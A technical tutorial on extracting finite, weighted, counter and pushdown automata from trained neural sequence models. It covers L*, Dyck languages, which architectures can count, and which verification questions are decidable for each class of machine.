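# Extracting weighted, counter and pushdown automata from trained sequence models

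## What extraction produces, and the kinds of machine it can target

Automaton extraction constructs a formal machine, either an automaton or a grammar, that imitates a trained neural network. An analyst then studies the machine instead of the network. The networks process strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet, such as characters or the events in a log. Many are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, after each symbol. Newer work also covers transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

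Extracting an automaton is useful because a program can search it exhaustively. Suppose someone wants to know whether a bracket-checking network ever accepts a string that begins with a closing bracket. Infinitely many strings begin that way, so testing may find a failure but cannot rule one out. With an automaton of a thousand states, a program can follow the transition for `)` from the initial state, visit every state reachable from there and check whether any of them is accepting. If none is, the automaton rejects every string that begins with `)`. A program can't search an RNN this way because the hidden state is a vector of real numbers. Even if each number is stored in 32 bits, a vector of 100 numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values.

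*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) argues that explanations of single predictions do not characterise the model as a whole. A symbolic substitute does if it is faithful, since results about the extracted machine apply to the network only as far as the two agree. The network may also accept a different language from the one its designers intended. Extraction has found misclassified strings in RNNs that scored 100% on both training and test data.

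Extraction can target machines other than finite automata. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) list earlier methods that produced finite automata, weighted automata, hidden Markov models and probabilistic automata. Their own method produces machines that can read an infinite alphabet, such as vectors of floating-point numbers. Weiss's (2021) tutorial, *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, has a map of the field that adds context-free grammars and visibly pushdown automata.

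### Acceptors and language models

The choice of target machine depends first on what the network outputs. An acceptor, often called a "recognizer", accepts or rejects every string, and the strings it accepts form its language. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) builds one by passing the network's last hidden vector through a linear map and a logistic function. This gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the string if the number is at least ½. A language model instead gives a probability, after each prefix, to every possible next symbol and to the end of the string. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities given to each of its symbols and to its end.

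The theorems that sort languages by the machines they require are about acceptors, machines that answer yes or no for each string. Butoi and colleagues criticize a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues for training networks to turn strings into other strings and then drawing conclusions about a hierarchy of yes-or-no languages. A language model assigns probabilities to strings, so it needs an extra rule to accept or reject them. Accepting every string whose probability is at least some cut-off *t* fails for infinite languages, because the probabilities of all strings add up to no more than 1 and so at most 1/*t* strings can qualify. Under this rule, even a perfect language model of balanced brackets would reject all but finitely many balanced strings. An analyst who wants a yes-or-no machine from a language model therefore has to choose the rule carefully, or else extract a machine that also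 outputs numbers.

### Finite automata and the L* algorithm

The simplest acceptor is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite set of states, one initial and some accepting, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA starts in the initial state, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

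Most query-based extraction methods descend from L*, the algorithm introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). L* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher, and in extraction the network serves as the teacher. The teacher answers membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed DFA recognizes exactly that language. If the DFA does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA classifies incorrectly.

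L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and an entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language and 0 otherwise. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix completes one to a string in the language but not the other. The algorithm keeps one access string for each state found so far and fills in rows for these strings and for each of them extended by one symbol. The table is closed if every extended string has the same row as some access string. A closed table defines a DFA whose states are the access strings. On each symbol, a state moves to the access string whose row matches that of the extended string, and a state accepts if its entry under the empty suffix is 1.

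An Oxford lecture, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, runs the algorithm on the language of strings of *a* and *b* in which the number of *b*'s leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. At the start, the empty string ε is the only access string and the only suffix. The strings ε, *a* and *b* are all outside the language, so the table is closed, and the proposed DFA has one state and rejects everything. The teacher returns *bbb* as a counterexample.

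L* now finds the point at which the proposed DFA went wrong. It replaces each prefix of the counterexample by the access string of the state that the DFA had reached, and asks again. With nothing replaced, the string is *bbb*, which is in the language. With the first *b* replaced by ε, it is *bb*, which is not. So *b* needs a state of its own, and the suffix *bb* separates it from ε. The next table has these two access strings, and it is closed because *bb* has the same row as ε. The two-state DFA still rejects everything, *bbb* is again a counterexample, and this time the answer changes at the second *b*. The string *bb* becomes an access string and *b* becomes a suffix:

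| Prefix | ε | *b* | *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (access) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* (access) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *bb* (access) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *bba* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *bbb* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matches that of no access string, so the table is not closed. L* makes *bbb* the fourth access string. Its extension *bbbb* has the row 0, 0, 0, the same as ε, and *bbba* has the same row as *bbb*, so the table is closed again. L* then proposes a DFA with four states in a ring, where *b* moves to the next state and *a* leaves the state unchanged, and the teacher confirms it.

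Angluin's own version adds every prefix of the counterexample as a row. Two access strings may then have equal rows, so the learner must also check the table for consistency. The course notes *Learning Automata* (2024) repair an inconsistency by adding a column: if two prefixes have equal rows but their extensions by a symbol *x* differ under some suffix *e*, the learner adds *xe*.

The lecture's version needs a modest number of queries. For a language whose smallest DFA has *m* states, over an alphabet of *s* symbols and with counterexamples of at most *n* symbols, it needs at most *m* equivalence queries, about *m* log *n* membership queries to process the counterexamples, and *m*²(1 + *s*) to fill the table. For the example, the bounds are 4 equivalence queries (the run took 3) and 48 table entries. Membership queries alone are not enough, because if the target accepts only a single long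 string, like a password, a learner without equivalence queries can only guess. This is a problem for extraction, since a network readily answers membership queries but has no built-in way to answer equivalence queries. Extraction methods differ largely in how they approximate them.

### Why no finite automaton accepts aⁿbⁿ

L*'s guarantee holds only if the language is regular. The standard example of a non-regular language is *aⁿbⁿ*, the strings *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, in which some number of *a*'s is followed by equally many *b*'s. Suppose a DFA with *k* states accepted exactly these strings. The prefixes *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on, up to *k* + 1 letters, outnumber the states, so two of them, *aⁱ* and *aʲ* with *i* ≠ *j*, lead to the same state. Reading *bⁱ* from there leads to a single state, which must accept because *aⁱbⁱ* is in the language and must reject because *aʲbⁱ* is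 not. So no such DFA exists for any *k*. In the observation table, every additional *a* produces a new row, so L* would keep adding states as long as the teacher kept supplying counterexamples.

Brackets raise the same difficulty. The Dyck-*k* language consists of the correctly nested strings over *k* kinds of bracket. Dyck-1, which uses only `(` and `)`, contains `()`, `(())` and `()(())` but not `(()` or `)(`. The argument above, with `(` for *a* and `)` for *b*, shows that no DFA accepts Dyck-1. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) explain in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* that a finite-state description would need infinitely many states because nesting can go ever deeper.

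A DFA can recognize nesting up to any fixed depth *d* with *d* + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to *d* and one for strings that have already failed. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) use this to describe the full language as the union of the languages accepted by an infinite sequence of DFAs, each accepting a little more than the one before. A DFA extracted from a network that handles brackets well may therefore be accurate on every string tested and still fail to capture the general rule.

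### Counters and stacks

One remedy is to give the automaton unbounded memory. The smallest such addition is a single non-negative integer that the automaton can raise, lower and test for zero, which makes it a one-counter automaton. For Dyck-1, it adds one at each `(` and subtracts one at each `)`. It rejects if a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero, and accepts if the counter is at zero at the end. Muškardin and Burgstaller use this procedure to filter out badly nested strings before learning starts.

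With two kinds of bracket, the counter is no longer enough, because it records how many brackets are open but not which kind must be closed next. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* opening brackets, and each has a different closing sequence. An automaton with *q* states whose counter changes by at most one per symbol can reach at most *q*(*n* + 1) combinations of state and counter value, which is too few to distinguish all the sequences when *n* is large.

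A pushdown automaton has a stack instead. It can push a symbol onto the top or pop the top one off. The most recent unclosed bracket is therefore always on top, so Dyck-2 or Dyck-50 is no harder than Dyck-1. Pushdown automata recognise the same languages that context-free grammars generate. A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules, each replacing one variable with a string of symbols and variables. Three rules suffice for Dyck-1, replacing D with the empty string, (D) or DD. The grammar produces `()()` by rewriting D as DD, then each D as (D), then each remaining D as the empty string. Dyck languages matter beyond brackets because, as Yellin and Weiss recall, a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger derives every context-free language from some Dyck language. The derivation keeps only the strings that a suitable finite automaton accepts, then replaces each symbol with a fixed string.

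In a general pushdown automaton, the height of the stack can depend on choices that the input does not reveal. *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2005) defines the visibly pushdown automaton (VPA), whose alphabet is divided into three disjoint parts so that the current symbol alone determines whether the machine pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. A VPA can recognize Dyck-1, with `(` as the push symbol and `)` as the pop symbol. The corresponding grammars are visibly pushdown grammars (VPGs). Because of this restriction, some questions that are undecidable for context-free grammars in general are decidable for VPAs, such as whether one machine accepts everything that another does.

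Which languages the restriction excludes depends on how the alphabet is divided. With *a* as push and *b* as pop, *aⁿbⁿ* is a visibly pushdown language but *bⁿaⁿ* is not. Muškardin and Burgstaller give the example of *aⁿbaⁿ*, which is not visibly pushdown because *a* would have to push in the first half and pop in the second. Alur and Madhusudan give a language that is excluded under every division: the strings with equally many *a*'s and *b*'s in any order. A one-counter automaton can recognise that language if its state records which letter is ahead and its counter records by how many. Counters and visible stacks can therefore each recognise languages that the other cannot. The VPA is limited by what the symbols reveal about when to push and pop rather than by a weak stack, since every context-free language becomes visibly pushdown once each symbol is labelled as push, pop or neither. Extracting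 a VPA therefore usually requires someone to supply the division of the alphabet, which is natural for brackets or program code but much less so for ordinary text.

Definitions of the class differ on whether strings must be well matched, which affects what an extracted machine covers. The VPA of Alur and Madhusudan can read a pop symbol on an empty stack and continue, whereas Da Silva and Yovine admit only well-matched strings. They extracted a two-rule grammar that generates exactly Dyck-1 from a transformer trained on that language. If the network also accepted `)(`, no grammar of this kind could represent that.

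### Numbers instead of memory

Weighted finite automata (WFAs) extend DFAs in another direction. They get no counter and no stack; what changes is the output, which is a number for each string instead of a yes or no. In the notation of Balle and Mohri, in *Learning Weighted Automata*, a WFA with *n* states consists of an initial vector α and a final vector β, each of length *n*, and an *n*-by-*n* matrix for every symbol. The value of a string is the initial vector times the matrices of its symbols, in order, times the final vector:

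f(x₁x₂…xₖ) = αᵀ A(x₁) A(x₂) ⋯ A(xₖ) β

A DFA is the special case in which all entries are 0 or 1 and each matrix row contains a single 1.

Two states are enough to compute the current depth of a bracket string. Let α be (1, 0) and β be (0, 1), let the matrix for `(` have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let the matrix for `)` have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Each opening bracket then adds one to the second component and each closing bracket subtracts one. Reading `(()` takes the vector from (1, 0) through (1, 1) and (1, 2) back to (1, 1), and the output is 1.

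When the number should be a probability, a natural target is the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a DFA in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol or the end of the string. A language model outputs the same kind of distribution, so the two are easy to compare. Butoi and colleagues require that the probabilities at each state, including the probability of stopping, sum to 1, and that the probabilities of all finite strings also sum to 1. For example, a three-state PDFA can generate brackets of depth at most 2. At depth 0 it stops or opens a bracket with probability ½ each, at depth 1 it opens or closes one with probability ½ each, and at depth 2 it always closes one. The string `()` then has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

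Weights and memory extend the DFA in different ways, so the classes do not form a single hierarchy from the DFA up to the pushdown automaton. The two-state WFA above tracks depth without limit, which no DFA can do, but it does not recognise Dyck-1, because it outputs 0 for both `()` and `)(`. No larger WFA can output 1 on the strings of Dyck-1 and 0 on all others either. Suppose one with *n* states did. The *n* + 1 vectors it reaches after 0, 1, …, *n* opening brackets have only *n* components each, so some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. Now let *j* closing brackets follow, for any *j* from 0 to *n*. Only the prefix with exactly *j* opening brackets contributes a 1, so the sum equals the *j*-th weight, which must therefore be zero. This holds for every *j*, so all the weights are zero, which is a contradiction. A one-counter automaton recognises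 Dyck-1, but it assigns no probabilities to the strings it accepts.

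## Deciding whether a finite automaton is too weak

An analyst usually tries a DFA first, because L* can build one for any network that answers membership queries. The successive DFAs stop changing only if the network's language is regular, and no finite run proves whether they will. The analyst has to judge whether a DFA is enough from how the DFAs grow, how many prefixes the network treats differently, and how the DFA performs on longer or more deeply nested strings.

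### Signs of unbounded memory

Growth in the extracted DFAs is informative when it follows a repeating pattern. On a network that has learned Dyck-1, each new DFA tends to accept nesting one level deeper than the last and to gain one state in the same place. Yellin and Weiss assume that an unknown rule produces each DFA in such a sequence from the previous one, and they infer a grammar from the rules they recover. The pattern usefully appears early, before the runs slow down. L* ran for 400 seconds on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an RNN with an extra memory vector, trained on *aⁿbⁿ*. It reached DFAs that were correct up to *n* = 20, and the last few took about a minute each to build.

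A rising state count alone is little evidence that a finite automaton is too weak. L* also produces a long series of growing hypotheses when the language is regular but its smallest DFA has a thousand states, or when the network makes mistakes. In a run on a network trained on Dyck-3 with three neutral letters added, the hypotheses were recognisable fragments of the language up to 26 states. The next hypothesis had 47 states because L* had begun to encode the network's errors, such as accepting `[([a]])`.

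Counting prefixes gives a more direct measure. Two prefixes are distinguishable if some suffix separates them, as in L*'s observation table. Each then needs a state of its own, so a set of prefixes that are all distinguishable from one another sets a minimum size for the DFA. The largest such set grows very differently from one language to another:

| Language | Distinguishable prefixes of up to *n* symbols | *n* = 10 |
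|---|---|---|
| Strings with an even number of *b*'s | 2 | 2 |
| Dyck-1 | *n* + 2 | 12 |
| Dyck-2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2,048 |

The growth rate also helps in choosing a richer machine to try. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) classifies machines by whether the number of internal configurations they can reach on strings of up to *n* symbols is constant, polynomial or exponential in *n*. The argument that one counter is too few for Dyck-2 extends to several. If each of *c* counters changes by at most one per symbol and may go below zero, its value stays between −*n* and *n*, so a machine with *q* states reaches at most *q*(2*n* + 1)ᶜ configurations, which is polynomial in *n*. Exponential growth in distinguishable prefixes therefore rules out counters as well as DFAs. Polynomial growth is compatible with counters but does not prove that they suffice.

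In practice, the count of distinguishable prefixes is only an estimate. The suffixes must lengthen along with the prefixes, since separating depth 10 from depth 11 in Dyck-1 takes at least ten closing brackets. Dyck-2 has four brackets, which form 1,398,101 strings of up to 10 symbols, so the analyst has to sample and may miss some distinctions, which lowers the count. The model's errors can raise it, because one misclassified string can separate two prefixes that are equivalent in the intended language. A trend over several lengths is therefore more reliable evidence than any single count.

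The remaining check compares the DFA with the network on strings longer or deeper than those used to build it. A DFA that handles brackets up to depth 10 rejects every deeper string, so it abruptly stops agreeing with a good network at depth 11. The network may also fail on these strings, which can be checked by comparing it with the intended language. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, trained LSTMs to predict closing brackets of two kinds while leaving every second nesting depth out of the training set. With 10 hidden units (components of the hidden state), the error on the omitted depths averaged 5.9 times the error on the others. If a network hasn't learned the general rule, a DFA that disagrees with the rule may still describe the network fairly well.

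The choice of test strings matters as much as their length. Only about one in 64,000 strings of 20 Dyck-2 brackets is balanced, so a DFA that rejects everything would agree with a perfect network on almost all uniformly random strings of that length. The test set needs balanced strings at each nesting depth, along with unbalanced strings that differ from them by a bracket or two.

### What staying finite costs

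Suppose the analyst accepts a limit on depth and asks for a DFA anyway. For Dyck-*k* cut off at depth *m*, the DFA needs one state for every possible sequence of unclosed brackets. There is one sequence of length 0, *k* of length 1, *k*² of length 2 and so on up to *k*ᵐ, which makes

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵐ = (*k*ᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* − 1)

live states, meaning states from which the DFA can still accept. One more state handles strings that have already failed. For two kinds of bracket and depth 10 the formula gives 2,047 live states. By the bound in the previous section, L* may need about 21 million table entries to learn this DFA.

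Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, prove that an LSTM can generate Dyck-*k* up to depth *m* with 3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m* hidden units, far fewer than the number of states a finite automaton needs. "Generate" here means that the network gives every permitted next symbol a probability of at least some fixed ε, and every other symbol less than ε. This cut-off applies to each symbol rather than to the whole string, so infinitely many strings can pass it.

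| Kinds of bracket | Maximum depth | Live DFA states | LSTM units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 40 |
| 8 | 5 | 37,449 | 40 |
| 128 | 5 | about 34.6 billion | 100 |

The construction stores a stack in the LSTM's memory vector. With two kinds of bracket and depth 10, the 20 units form ten slots of two units each. At an opening bracket, the input gate lets the network write to the first free slot. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top filled slot. The output gate exposes only the top filled slot, which is enough to predict the next closing bracket. A simple RNN without gates needs 40 units because it stores the results of pushing and popping separately.

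Hewitt and colleagues also show that no recurrent network can do better by more than a constant factor. The network must distinguish *k*ᵐ stacks of depth *m*, and *d* units of *p* bits each have only 2^(*dp*) configurations, so *d* must be at least *m* log₂ *k* / *p*. The number of units therefore grows in proportion to stack depth, while the number of DFA states grows exponentially.

### Which architectures can count

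The architecture gives some indication of what to expect before extraction. The early results concerned recurrent networks. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) distinguished the LSTM by its ability to count from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler gated network that many practitioners considered almost equivalent. An LSTM updates each memory component by adding the old value times a forget gate to a new value times an input gate. When both gates are 1 and the new value is +1 or −1, the component is a counter. A GRU takes a weighted average of its old value and a new value between −1 and 1, so its state stays in that interval and cannot count without limit.

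Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on *aⁿbⁿ* with *n* up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to *n* = 256, while the GRU accepted strings with one *b* too many once *n* passed 38. The LSTM also counted imperfectly, because its gates stopped slightly short of their extreme values. It might add 0.99 for each *a* but subtract only 0.98 for each *b*, and the difference accumulated.

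Later theory idealises networks as saturated, meaning that every activation is a step function. Merrill and colleagues show that a saturated GRU reaches a constant number of configurations and a saturated LSTM polynomially many. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, examines the machines that correspond to saturated LSTMs, which have several counters and take one step per symbol. These machines recognise *aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ*, which no context-free grammar generates, but not palindromes. Consistent with this, trained LSTMs achieve perfect results on Dyck-1 but fail on Dyck-2. The link from saturated to trained networks is a conjecture, though *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that saturated capacity often predicts what trained networks learn.

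Merrill also proves that a single counter can check whether a boolean expression in prefix notation, such as ∨ 0 1, is well formed, but that no number of counters can evaluate such expressions. Prefix counting explains why, since the 2ᵖ possible strings of *p* operators, each ∧ or ∨, all compute different functions of the values that follow. A network trained to accept well-formed expressions may therefore need only a counter, but one trained to accept only the true ones needs a more powerful machine.

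Work since 2024 has turned to state-space models and transformers, where a model that can count may still be unable to recognise some regular languages. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose update is linear in the previous state. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that these models can maintain unbounded counters. Yet Mamba cannot recognise parity, the language of bit strings with an even number of ones, which a two-state DFA recognises. Because the factor that multiplies Mamba's old state is never negative, its state converges to a limit on a string consisting only of ones, and odd and even lengths become indistinguishable.

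Transformers show a similar split. Much of the evidence uses C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a version of C-RASP can express, and fail on tasks that it provably cannot. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested this prediction on new languages. The transformers did not generalise on parity languages, but their accuracy on a length-generalisation test never fell below 96.8% on majority languages, which are not regular and depend on whether one symbol outnumbers another.

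*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express comparisons between polynomials in the symbol counts, which goes beyond the linear comparisons of C-RASP. But in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) find that exact counting depends on the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each symbol), and that performance drops sharply once the vocabulary is larger than that dimension. This problem affects text but not bracket languages, because their alphabets are tiny.

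An analyst should therefore expect a GRU trained on brackets to yield a depth-limited DFA, and look for counters in an LSTM, a state-space model or a transformer. These are only starting expectations. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) points out that transformers learn some languages inside each class that theorists have proposed for them and some outside it.

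### The finite-precision objection

A DFA is always enough in principle, because a computer has finite memory. As Korsky and Berwick (2019) explain in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, a simple RNN with *d* hidden units of *p* bits each has 2^(*dp*) possible hidden states, so a DFA with one state for each of them accepts the same language. It follows that no such network recognises Dyck-1 or *aⁿbⁿ* in full.

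The theorems about counting are consistent with this because they use a different definition of finite precision. Weiss and colleagues restrict precision without bounding the size of a counter. Sarrof and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, allowing a fixed number of bits after the binary point and as many as necessary before it. If the total width is fixed, a counter can hold only finitely many values. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, prove that state-space models with fixed-width arithmetic recognize only regular languages, while those with unbounded precision can recognize some non-regular ones.

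Even the number format affects what a model can compute. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that the same state-space architecture cannot count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic but can count modulo every even number with unsigned integers. The objection fails only where memory grows with the input, as in the stack-augmented RNN of *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022), which can recognise every context-free language.

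For most networks an analyst will meet, then, the objection is correct that an equivalent finite automaton exists. But its existence is a poor reason to extract it, because even a small network has far too many hidden states to list. Merging equivalent states helps, but the table above shows that with only two kinds of bracket, even the smallest DFA has more than two million states at depth 20.

A DFA also omits the rule that makes its states resemble one another. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the sizes their formula gives, with up to 128 kinds of bracket and depth up to 5, and tested them on strings up to twice as long as any in training. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.0001 in every configuration, although in the larger ones training had covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks. A network that had memorised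 an unrelated state for each stack would have had no basis for handling stacks absent from training.

An automaton that encodes the full rule has the opposite fault, because it is correct on strings that the network gets wrong. For the LSTM that handled *aⁿbⁿ* up to *n* = 256, a DFA correct up to *n* = 20 wrongly rejects the strings from *n* = 21 to 256. A one-counter automaton with a handful of states agrees with the network on all of these strings and differs from it only at larger *n*, where the network's count has drifted. The counter automaton is the better description, provided that the analyst reports the range over which it holds. Yellin and Weiss deliberately look for a grammar that explains the bounded language the network has learned and extends it to unlimited depth.

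### When a DFA remains the right choice

If the hypotheses settle and the prefix count levels off, the language is probably regular over any range that matters, and a richer machine would only make the analysis harder. A DFA can also be adequate when the inputs are limited in length. No balanced string of up to 100 brackets goes deeper than 50, so a DFA with 52 states decides Dyck-1 correctly on every string up to that length. With the same limit, however, a DFA for Dyck-2 would need more than two quadrillion states.

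Shallow nesting helps in the same way if there are few kinds of bracket. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that in natural language, clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep. At depth 3, a finite automaton needs 15 live states for two kinds of bracket and about 10¹⁵ for 100,000 kinds, roughly the size of a vocabulary. For 100,000 kinds, their construction needs an LSTM of only 150 units.

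A DFA can also be the better choice when the analyst wants to find the network's mistakes. The 47-state hypothesis for Dyck-3 described balanced brackets poorly, but it led directly to the string `[([a]])`, which the network wrongly accepted. A grammar for the intended rule would have rejected that string and hidden the error.

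## Choosing the class by the questions that must be answered

Richer machines describe more of a network's behaviour, but algorithms can answer fewer questions about them. If an analyst extracts a context-free grammar, a program can check that the grammar generates no forbidden string. No program can check, for every grammar, that it generates all the required ones. The analyst should therefore know which question matters before choosing the machine. Five questions cover most uses:

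- Emptiness: does the machine accept any string at all?
- Safety: does it accept only allowed strings?
- Coverage: does it accept all required strings?
- Equivalence: do two machines accept the same strings?
- Inclusion: does one machine accept every string that another accepts?

A DFA describes the allowed strings for safety and the required strings for coverage. An inclusion test is needed when the specification itself requires a counter or a stack, such as "accept only balanced brackets".

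A weighted machine returns a number, so most of the questions need a threshold *t*. Emptiness is then the question of whether any string has a value above *t*, safety is whether any forbidden string does, and coverage is whether every required string has a value of at least *t*. Two machines are equivalent if they give every string the same value, and the first is included in the second if its value for a string is never above the second's.

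Many of the answers are decades old. Rabin and Scott (1959) gave the basic algorithms for finite automata, and Hopcroft and Karp (1971) gave a near-linear equivalence test for DFAs. Dijkstra (1959) supplied the shortest-path method that works for PDFAs. For WFAs, the equivalence results come from Schützenberger (1961) and Tzeng (1992), and the undecidability of threshold questions comes from Paz (1971). Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir (1961) settled the main questions about grammars, and Minsky (1961) settled those about two-counter machines. Ginsburg and Greibach (1966) studied deterministic pushdown automata but left open the question of equivalence, which Sénizergues (2001) settled. Valiant and Paterson (1975) showed that equivalence is decidable for deterministic one-counter automata, and Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013) showed that it is NL-complete. The results for VPAs come from Alur and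 Madhusudan.

| Machine | Emptiness | Safety | Coverage | Equivalence | Inclusion | Original theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | linear | polynomial | polynomial | near-linear | polynomial | Rabin and Scott; Hopcroft and Karp for equivalence |
| PDFA | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | same as equivalence | Dijkstra for best paths; Tzeng for equivalence |
| WFA, rational weights | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | polynomial | undecidable | Paz; Schützenberger and Tzeng for equivalence |
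| Deterministic one-counter automaton | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NL-complete | undecidable | Valiant and Paterson; Böhm and colleagues for equivalence; Minsky for inclusion |
| VPA | cubic | polynomial | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Alur and Madhusudan |
| Deterministic VPA | cubic | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | Alur and Madhusudan |
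| Deterministic pushdown automaton | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | decidable | undecidable | Ginsburg and Greibach; Sénizergues for equivalence |
| Context-free grammar | polynomial | polynomial | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir |
| Two or more counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | Minsky |

NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and every problem in it has a polynomial-time algorithm. An EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

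### Finite automata, with and without probabilities

For DFAs, all five questions reduce to a search over pairs of states. To test inclusion, a program runs both automata on the same symbols and visits every pair of states that they can reach together. If it finds a pair in which the first accepts and the second rejects, inclusion fails, and the symbols on the path to that pair form a counterexample. Two automata with a thousand states each have at most a million pairs.

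A PDFA needs only slightly more work, because each string follows a single path and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. To find the most probable forbidden string, a program pairs the PDFA with a DFA for the forbidden strings and looks for the path with the largest product. Taking negative logarithms turns products into sums, which makes this an ordinary shortest-path problem.

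If we forbid strings that reach depth 2 in the first section's three-state PDFA for brackets of depth at most 2, the most probable forbidden string is `(())`, with probability ½ × ½ × 1 × ½ × ½ = 1/16. No forbidden string therefore exceeds a threshold of 0.1, but together they have probability 1/3. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the probabilities of ever reaching depth 2 from depths 0 and 1, then *h*₀ = ½*h*₁ and *h*₁ = ½ + ½*h*₀, which gives *h*₀ = 1/3. Both the highest single probability and the total are easy to calculate, but anyone reporting on safety should state which one they are giving, because many improbable strings can add up to a large risk.

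Two of the numerical questions are less useful for PDFAs. Coverage fails for any infinite set of required strings and any positive threshold, because only finitely many strings can reach the threshold. Inclusion is the same as equivalence, because if one distribution never exceeds the other and both sum to 1, they must be equal.

### Why weighted automata are easy to compare and hard to bound

A finite amount of linear algebra is enough to compare two WFAs on infinitely many strings. In *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, Kiefer (2020) begins by building one WFA that computes the difference between the two. Its matrices contain those of the two automata in separate blocks, and its initial vector joins the first automaton's initial vector to the negative of the second's. The two automata are equivalent exactly when this new WFA gives every string the value 0.

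The program then collects vectors that the difference automaton can reach. It starts with the initial vector, multiplies each vector it keeps by each symbol's matrix, and keeps a result only if it isn't a weighted sum of the vectors already kept. If the vectors have *n* components, the program can keep at most *n* of them, so the process stops. Every reachable vector is a weighted sum of the kept ones, so if the final vector's product with each kept vector is 0, the difference automaton assigns 0 to every string.

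For example, the two-state WFA from the first section computes the depth of a bracket string. A three-state WFA can compute the same depth by counting opening and closing brackets separately and subtracting at the end. The difference automaton has five states and starts at (1, 0, −1, 0, 0). Reading `(` leads to (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), and reading `)` leads to (1, −1, −1, 0, −1). These three vectors are linearly independent, and the vectors for the four strings of length 2 are linear combinations of them. The final vector (0, 1, 0, 1, −1) has dot product 0 with each of the three, so seven vector calculations prove that the two automata agree on every string.

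For two automata with *n*₁ and *n*₂ states over *s* symbols, the method needs on the order of *s*(*n*₁ + *n*₂)³ arithmetic operations. If the automata differ, it returns a string of at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1 symbols on which they differ. Schützenberger's work already implied a polynomial-time algorithm, according to Kiefer, but Tzeng first stated one explicitly. A randomised variant, described in *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013), is often faster. It keeps a single vector and multiplies it at each step by a random combination of the symbol matrices. A non-zero result proves that the automata differ, and the chance of missing a difference can be made as small as desired.

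This argument works only for equations. The condition "equals 0" carries over from a set of vectors to all their weighted sums, but "is at most *t*" does not, because the weights can be large or negative. Post's correspondence problem shows how much harder the threshold question is. Given a list of pairs of strings, the problem is to find a sequence of pairs whose first strings, joined in order, spell the same string as their second strings. With the pairs (*a*, *ab*) and (*ba*, *a*), joining them in order gives *aba* on each side. Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm solves the problem for every list.

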